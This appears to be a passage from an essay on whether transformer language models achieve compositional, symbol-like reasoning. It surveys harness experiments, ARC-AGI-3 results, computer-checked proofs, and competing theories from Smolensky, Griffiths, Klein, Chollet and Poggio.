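Attention alone doesn't explain what models achieve by writing out steps, because models with the same attention layers perform very differently. The Apple study compared pairs of reasoning and plain models that shared the same underlying network. Developers turn a plain model into a reasoning model mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The paired models did about equally well on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones, even when the plain models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. Attention lets a model look up an earlier step, but whether that step is useful depends on training.

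The software around the model matters too. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting the work into tiny steps for separate model calls. Models applying the same rule in one long text had failed at eight disks. Without any correction, a model would have to average no more than one mistake in about 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of a perfect run.

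Engineers call such software a harness. It decides what text a model receives, runs the code the model writes and returns the results. A common kind adds everything that happens to one growing text, so the prompt becomes longer and less familiar to the model as the job goes on. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a different kind, the Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long input outside the prompt, as a variable in a programming session. To count the complaints in a file of 100,000 messages, the model can write a program that cuts the file into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and adds up the answers. Each copy gets a short prompt of a familiar kind, even if the whole task is new.

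A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With a recursive harness, which let the model call copies of itself, scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the same model learned the short tasks well, often faster, but improved much less on the long ones. A harness that could run code but not call copies of the model also did well on tasks a program could do entirely, but fell behind on tasks that required reading and judging each piece.

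Training on the short tasks carried over poorly to eight harder benchmarks with different structures. These are average scores across the eight:

| System | Qwen3-30B (weaker) | Qwen3.8-27B (stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| In the recursive harness | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| In the harness, after training on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |

The harness hurt the weaker model and helped the stronger one, so a model has to know how to break up a problem to benefit from it. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then trained the stronger model on 8,015 worked solutions to artificial tasks, which raised its average to 58.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had designed those tasks, after seeing separate examples from the benchmarks, so that the same method would solve both. The tests had new content for the trained model but required a method it had already learned, so this is a milder kind of generalisation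 than the title suggests.

Their last experiment comes closest to testing composition. They took 87 problems that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in fours, so that the model needed each answer to unlock the next problem. If success on each problem were independent, the model should have finished about 90% of the strings, but it finished 55.2%. Telling it to hand the rest of each string to a fresh copy of the whole harness lowered this to 47.2%, but after training on examples of doing so, it finished 77.5%. So even in a system built for composition, the model was worse at combining skills than at using them separately, and practice in combining them closed much of the gap.

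### ARC-AGI-3

The same effect appears in the most advanced models. ARC-AGI-3 is the latest of François Chollet's reasoning tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's March 2026 paper "ARC-AGI-3" reports that people could solve all the test's environments at launch, while leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

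Both figures count heavily against the view that these models only recall what they have seen, since the test problems are unfamiliar. The gap of nearly 30 points comes from the setup, not the network. Treating the lower score as the "real" one would be a mistake, because people also do better with a notebook, and we don't judge whether they can think only by how they do without one. But crediting the transformer architecture with the 100% requires explaining what the adapted setup contributed.

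### Proofs that a computer has checked

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each step has a fixed probability of error, and errors are rarely corrected by chance, the probability of a correct result shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Formal proofs are a hard test of this argument, because the software that checks them rejects the whole proof if one inference is invalid.

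In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to its "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem", dozens of agents completed the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

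These proofs are far longer than any multiplication in *Faith and Fate*, and every step is correct. The exponential argument doesn't apply to them because it holds only for systems that can't detect their mistakes, and these agents can retry a step when the checker rejects it. If an agent succeeds on nine attempts in ten and the checker catches every failure, the agent needs about 1.1 attempts per step on average, so a proof ten times as long takes ten times as much work.

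A formal proof is also compositional in a strict sense. Agents state a lemma once and apply it to new cases, and the checker ensures that it means the same thing each time. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted constituents to keep their meaning in a similar way, though the network may not have this constancy internally.

Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents were translating, although a translator who finds errors in the original has done more than match patterns. There was no human proof to follow for VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of it in November 2026, with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". Lean could reject a bad step in those proofs, but it couldn't suggest what to write instead.

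## Which accounts of intelligence fit these results?

People who think intelligence needs symbols can cite the proofs of VP ≠ VNP because Lean is an ordinary symbolic program, and people who think it doesn't can cite them because neural networks wrote them. Much of the evidence about transformers can be read both ways like this, which is why several accounts of intelligence remain plausible. They differ mainly over whether the symbols are in the architecture of the mind, the weights of a trained network, the problems that minds have to solve, or a program that runs beside the network.

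### Symbols in the architecture

Classicists still hold Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that the parts of thoughts can be recombined because thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum restated the case in 2023 in "The best game in town". Gary Marcus supports them, arguing that neural networks fail outside the range of their training.

Classicists' best evidence is the pattern of the failures. For example, versions of Lake and Baroni's transformer had trouble with "four times" when training left that length out. A system with a repetition rule that takes a number has no such gap, though the classicist has to assume that the rule takes any number, a point in the spirit of Aizawa's objection.

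The main problem for the classicists is that the systems with the best claim to have symbols have done worse at language than transformers, which have the weakest claim. Smolensky and colleagues observe that a complete set of rewriting rules for English would give a symbolic program perfect compositional generalisation across the language. Linguists and programmers tried for decades to write such a set and never succeeded, while transformers write complex English with almost no grammatical mistakes.

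Classicists can reply with the second half of the 1988 dilemma, that a network which recombines reliably must be implementing symbols. Millière and Buckner write in *The AI Compositionality Debate* that philosophers still disagree about what implementing a language of thought requires. Until they agree, this reply is too easy, because classicists can count any success as evidence for symbols while still counting any failure as evidence against networks.

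### Symbols in the weights

Smolensky, who argued against Fodor and Pylyshyn in the 1980s, now offers the most detailed version of the idea that transformers implement symbols. His group starts from production systems, which several leading theories of human cognition use. A production system is a list of rules of the form "if the workspace looks like this, change it like that".

The system has to learn a template from one example. If "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", then "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" should become "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". This template turns "x was V by y" into "V (y, x)". Other templates consist of random symbols, so knowing English doesn't help with those.

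Smolensky and colleagues wrote a program of 29 rules for such tasks and compiled it into the weights of a modified transformer, with one layer and one head for each rule:

1. They divide the residual stream at each position into variables. One variable might record which slot of the template the token belongs to, and another its place within the slot.
2. The head's query holds the values that the rule's condition requires, and each key holds the values at one position. Attention goes to a single position that matches, with no blending.
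3. The value vector carries out the rule's action by writing new values into the stream.

Suppose the output so far is "chased (" and the first word of slot y comes next. Simplifying a little, the query is "slot y, first word". It matches the key at "a" in "a small black cat", so the head copies "a". The network needs no feed-forward layers because it only moves symbols.

The researchers also prove that rules of this kind can carry out any computation, using five rules for each instruction of a Turing machine. The proof requires the layers to repeat until no rule applies, so it applies to a looped transformer and doesn't conflict with the limits on a fixed stack of layers.

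The paper describes the work as a "vindication of symbolic theory", provided that trained language models use the same mechanisms. The weights were set by hand, so the construction shows what a transformer of this type can represent, but not what training produces. Trained transformers solve the same task with far fewer than 29 layers, so they can't be using a separate layer for each rule. The rules for nesting functions, as in swap(twice(ab), swap(c, d)), were still preliminary.

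An earlier experiment by Soulos and colleagues (2020) shows what confirmation would look like. They studied a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one word at a time, on the SCAN commands. They approximated its vector for "jump twice after run left" with a tensor product representation. When they subtracted the contribution of "twice" and added that of "thrice", the network produced the right actions for "jump thrice after run left". With more swaps, they got it to produce the actions for "walk thrice after look right". A constituent ought to allow this kind of replacement. Smolensky and colleagues propose the same kind of test for their own rules in trained transformers, with separate checks on the inputs, queries, keys and values for each rule.

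The findings from trained transformers so far are messier. The tags that bind names to countries resemble the variables in the hand-built network, and Smolensky and colleagues cite them as support. But the abstract symbols in Llama 3 carried traces of the particular words, and Li and Webb's small transformers followed the same patterns without some of the same heads. These models could be described as approximately implementing a symbolic program, but the program would explain only what they get right, and their errors would need a different explanation.

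### Symbols in the problem

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Taylor Webb argue instead that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly no longer shows that their mental processes are symbolic. The case for symbols in the human mind rested on these abilities because, for a long time, only symbolic models shared them. Now neural networks do too.

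Some of the evidence concerns productivity. In 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote, the grammatical structure matched no sentence in its training data, and large models generally follow the rules of syntax when they write something new.

Other evidence concerns inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one solution when the data allow many. Told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid, one learner might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is valid too, because it thinks of the number line, while another might guess "3, 4 → 3", because that string shares a character with the example. After McCoy and Griffiths trained a network on many small formal languages, it learned new ones from a few examples. This is evidence against the earlier view among cognitive scientists that only symbolic models could have biases like people's.

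Griffiths and colleagues keep symbols at Marr's computational level, as a description of the problem a mind solves. Logic and grammar define the right answers, and a network approximates them. This would also explain why people and language models share some errors, such as letting their knowledge of the world affect whether they judge an argument valid.

The weak point, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge, is where the networks' abilities come from. Language models learn from text, mathematics and computer code, all of which symbolic systems help to generate, and they need trillions of words, whereas children hear an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Networks trained on that many words are much less impressive, and those trained on video recorded from a child's point of view don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. The researchers reply that children also meet symbolic systems, especially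 at school, but they concede that training on code is not a realistic stand-in for that. If no network could learn from a child's data without built-in symbols, classicists would again have a strong argument.

They also claim that networks trained by meta-learning capture the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. They cite Lake and Baroni's experiment, but it supports a weaker claim, because a symbolic program with built-in errors did about as well.

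Even if the comparison with people holds up, the argument only removes a reason for believing in mental symbols. A network might have learned to implement symbols, in which case its behaviour would be no evidence against them. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and include research on the inner workings of networks in their programme.

### Parts without symbols, and shortcuts

Millière and Buckner describe an option that the 1988 dilemma leaves out. A network might combine parts that aren't discrete symbols, using operations that aren't classical rules. They connect this with Smolensky's continuity principle, which holds that minds should encode information in numbers that vary smoothly. What a system learns about one vector then carries over to nearby vectors. Learning can proceed by small adjustments, whereas a symbolic learner has to search an enormous number of discrete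 possibilities. The system can also learn its encodings along with everything else.

A rule over discrete symbols ignores what fills its slots, but if the parts are continuous, the filler should have some effect on the result. The traces of particular words in Llama 3's symbols fit the continuous account, as does the gap between yellow and green in Lake and Baroni's model. Of the accounts that put some structure inside the network, this one probably fits the measurements best. It is also the hardest to refute, since it is compatible with rules that work almost perfectly and rules that work badly.

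Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers model the text they are trained on and can't be using or modelling the abilities with which people wrote it. Klein classifies formats for information by the order they guarantee. A set has no order, a list has exactly one, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. Most theories of human language since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s have needed trees or something like them, but Klein argues that a transformer's residual stream supports lists at best.

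On this reading, transformers learn shortcuts to automata. An automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. A shortcut reaches the same final state in a few parallel layers, like a circuit that adds up all the turns of a dial at once. Klein doesn't mean this as a dismissal, since on this view language is partly a technology for producing new text from old, and models have learned to use it by different means from ours.

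Smolensky's construction is a problem for the claim about lists. In the hand-built network, variables in the stream record which phrase and which part of the template each token belongs to, and heads match on those variables. This gives the network both tree-like labels and operations that use them. Each level of nesting needs another variable, which limits the depth, and the attention isn't quite standard. Still, a close relative of the transformer can work with small trees, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do. Klein used the first-generation GPT for examples and archived the paper in August 2025 as a draft that was "not entirely" satisfactory, while standing by the general argument.

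### Symbols beside the network

Chollet, who calls language models databases of programs, proposes combining neural networks with symbolic search. As The Decoder describes his design, a network extracts reusable building blocks from large amounts of data and stores them in a library. For a new problem, the network identifies promising blocks, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. Any useful new block goes into the library.

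The network keeps the search manageable. With 200 blocks, there are 200⁵, or 320 billion, possible five-step programs. If the network narrows the choice to ten blocks, only 100,000 remain, and a computer can try them all.

His most recent statements go further. In April 2026 Ndea, the laboratory he founded, described its goal as "An alternative to Deep Learning itself", which it calls Symbolic Descent. Y Combinator's list of topics for a podcast with him about ARC-AGI-3 includes "compact symbolic programs" that replace neural networks. The program itself seems to do the learning in this approach, whereas in the older design a network guides the search for a program.

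Case and Danger tested how well search works alone in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their system has no neural network and looks for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of Chollet's test, at about $0.000035 a task. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is better than either system achieves alone.

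That supports the idea of two halves, but models that write code have since done much better. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an open model on limited hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, separate agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

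ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, must work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on how many actions it takes compared with people new to the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves.

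| System | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing the rules as a program | 95.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 writing the rules as a program | 98.98% |

The researchers didn't change the models' weights. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger setting or model and kept the better result. This inflates the totals a little but can't explain an 82-point gap.

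These systems already largely fit Chollet's design. A network proposes a program, and a computer runs it and exposes its mistakes. But the network writes the program as well as suggesting pieces for it, so there is no separate symbolic search as there is in his design. The scripts in an agent's files are a modest version of his library. The network also still needs an enormous amount of training, which Symbolic Descent is apparently meant to avoid. Frieder found no single component that accounted for the performance, so it is hard to credit the programs alone.

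Results obtained without a special harness for writing programs fit his view less well. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* described his long-standing view that current models are limited in novel situations. By July, the best verified score on a private set of games was 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on that set, using a standard setup that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored higher with the standard setup. The notes may account for some of the improvement, but keeping notes is very different from searching over programs.

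Chollet can still argue that a program-based learner would need far less data and computing power. ARC Prize put the cost of Astra's run at $26,000. Nobody has yet shown a program-based learner that matches these scores, so his claim about efficiency still depends on future work.

### Memory and small functions

Tomaso Poggio, who has worked on the theory of neural computation since the 1970s, argues in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (2026) that the basic operation of intelligence is retrieving one pattern when given another, a description that critics of attention use as a complaint. In his account, this operation began with reflexes that link a stimulus to a movement. Experience came to modify the links, evolution stacked them into circuits with feedback, and language and reasoning eventually grew out of deep stacks of memories.

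Attention fits because it is a smoothed lookup. If a query q and a key k both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2(q · k). With σ setting how sharply similarity counts,

exp(−|q − k|² / 2σ²) = exp(−1/σ²) × exp(q · k / σ²)

The first factor on the right is the same for every key, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The dot product then gives exactly the same weights as a bell curve that falls off with the distance between the query and the key. In real heads, key lengths vary, and longer keys get extra weight. Poggio treats the feed-forward network as a second memory whose keys are learned in training rather than taken from the text, so each layer does two lookups in a row.

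A small experiment replaced both parts of an image-recognising transformer with memory units of this kind. Accuracy on three standard image collections dropped by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, for example from 75.61% to 75.12%. The networks were small and not very accurate, so although the test shows that the parts are interchangeable at this scale, it is weak evidence about reasoning.

Lookup alone isn't enough, because associative networks are too weak for language or logic without recurrence and hidden states, as Poggio's earlier memo *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines* stated. In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) describe a machine that reads from an associative memory, updates its state and repeats, and that can compute whatever an ordinary computer can. They identify each transformer block with one such cycle. But an ordinary transformer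 runs a fixed number of blocks and then has to write a token, so the machine's power depends as much on the loop as on the memory. Smolensky's rules are equally universal, so universality can't favour either account.

The other half of Poggio's theory is composition. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) calls a function compositionally sparse if one can build it from functions that each take only a few inputs. Every function that a computer can calculate in reasonable time has this form, because programs consist of small steps.

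A network can need far fewer adjustable weights to approximate a function composed of smaller functions, each with few inputs. Approximating a general smooth function of n inputs to within an error ε takes about ε^(−n/s) weights, where s measures smoothness. With 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, that is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ weights. A function of two inputs takes about 100, so a million of them chained together would take about 100 million. This helps explain how networks learn from images and text with thousands of dimensions.

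A network's depth limits how many inputs it can combine. If every step takes two inputs, ten levels can draw on at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs, so the number of levels has to grow with the number of inputs. Poggio's definition mentions a fixed depth, but the theorem behind it allows the depth to grow. This agrees with the proofs about transformers, in which a fixed number of layers becomes insufficient as the input gets longer.

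Poggio predicts that if the feed-forward networks in a transformer compute small functions, researchers should be able to delete most of their weights. The number kept per neuron should depend on how many inputs the small functions take, not on the width of the network. He cites reports that language models still work after losing up to 99% of their weights in some cases. Any one such result is weak support, because a very large network could have many spare weights for other reasons. A better test would be to train models of several widths and check whether the number of necessary weights per neuron stays the same. If it changed, the theorem might still hold, because it establishes only that a sparse version of the function exists, not that training finds it.

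The theory's biggest difficulty is that it also fits systems that aren't systematic. A function that repeats yellow correctly less often than green is still made of small steps, and so is one that understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Systematicity depends on using the same function for the same job everywhere, and a system built from small functions doesn't necessarily do that. Poggio seems to see the gap. *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2026) treats reusability as a further constraint and counts fixed depth among the limitations of language models. He wrote the collection with Gemini and ChatGPT and describes it as a draft containing errors.

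As a theory of brains, attention must also explain where memories are stored. A transformer keeps the key and value for each position in a separate slot. Bhandarkar and McClelland (*Neural Computation Without Slots*, 2025) think that brains probably have no such slots, and build on a network that stores patterns in its connection strengths.

### Facts and explanations

The right data would settle some of these disputes. For each account, we can name a result that would count heavily against it.

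| Account | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Classicists | A network recombines as reliably as people do, and nothing inside it behaves like a symbol |
| Smolensky's group | Trained transformers fill in templates reliably, but their queries, keys and values fit no set of rules |
| Griffiths and colleagues | People easily pass the new tests that meta-learned networks fail, and wider training doesn't close the gap |
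| Klein | Changing a branch of a tree inside a trained model changes its output as the tree implies |
| Chollet | Networks that run no programs learn unfamiliar games as cheaply as systems that search for programs |
| Poggio | Wider networks need more weights per neuron to do the same job |

The easiest of these tests would be to give people the queries that Willkomm and colleagues wrote, in which a model had to reverse three blocks of colours. Classicists and Griffiths's group disagree about whether people would do any better than the model.

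Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If every test of Smolensky's rules succeeded in a trained model, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the rules explain the model's behaviour and the network is merely the hardware. Smolensky and colleagues would predict the same outputs and accept the rules, but they would add that the network explains how a system could learn the rules from data, which purely symbolic programs haven't managed.

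Griffiths's group and the classicists are partly in this position too. Both can say that grammar explains why a speaker accepts one sentence and rejects another. They differ over whether the grammar also describes steps in the speaker's head. That is a factual question about people, and it is hard to answer because researchers can't swap vectors inside a person as they can inside Llama 3.

The argument with Chollet is about what counts as the system. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, both the network and the program are necessary. One can say that a transformer solved the game with a tool, or that a hybrid of network and symbols solved it. The scores are the same either way, but the result is an achievement of attention only under the first description.
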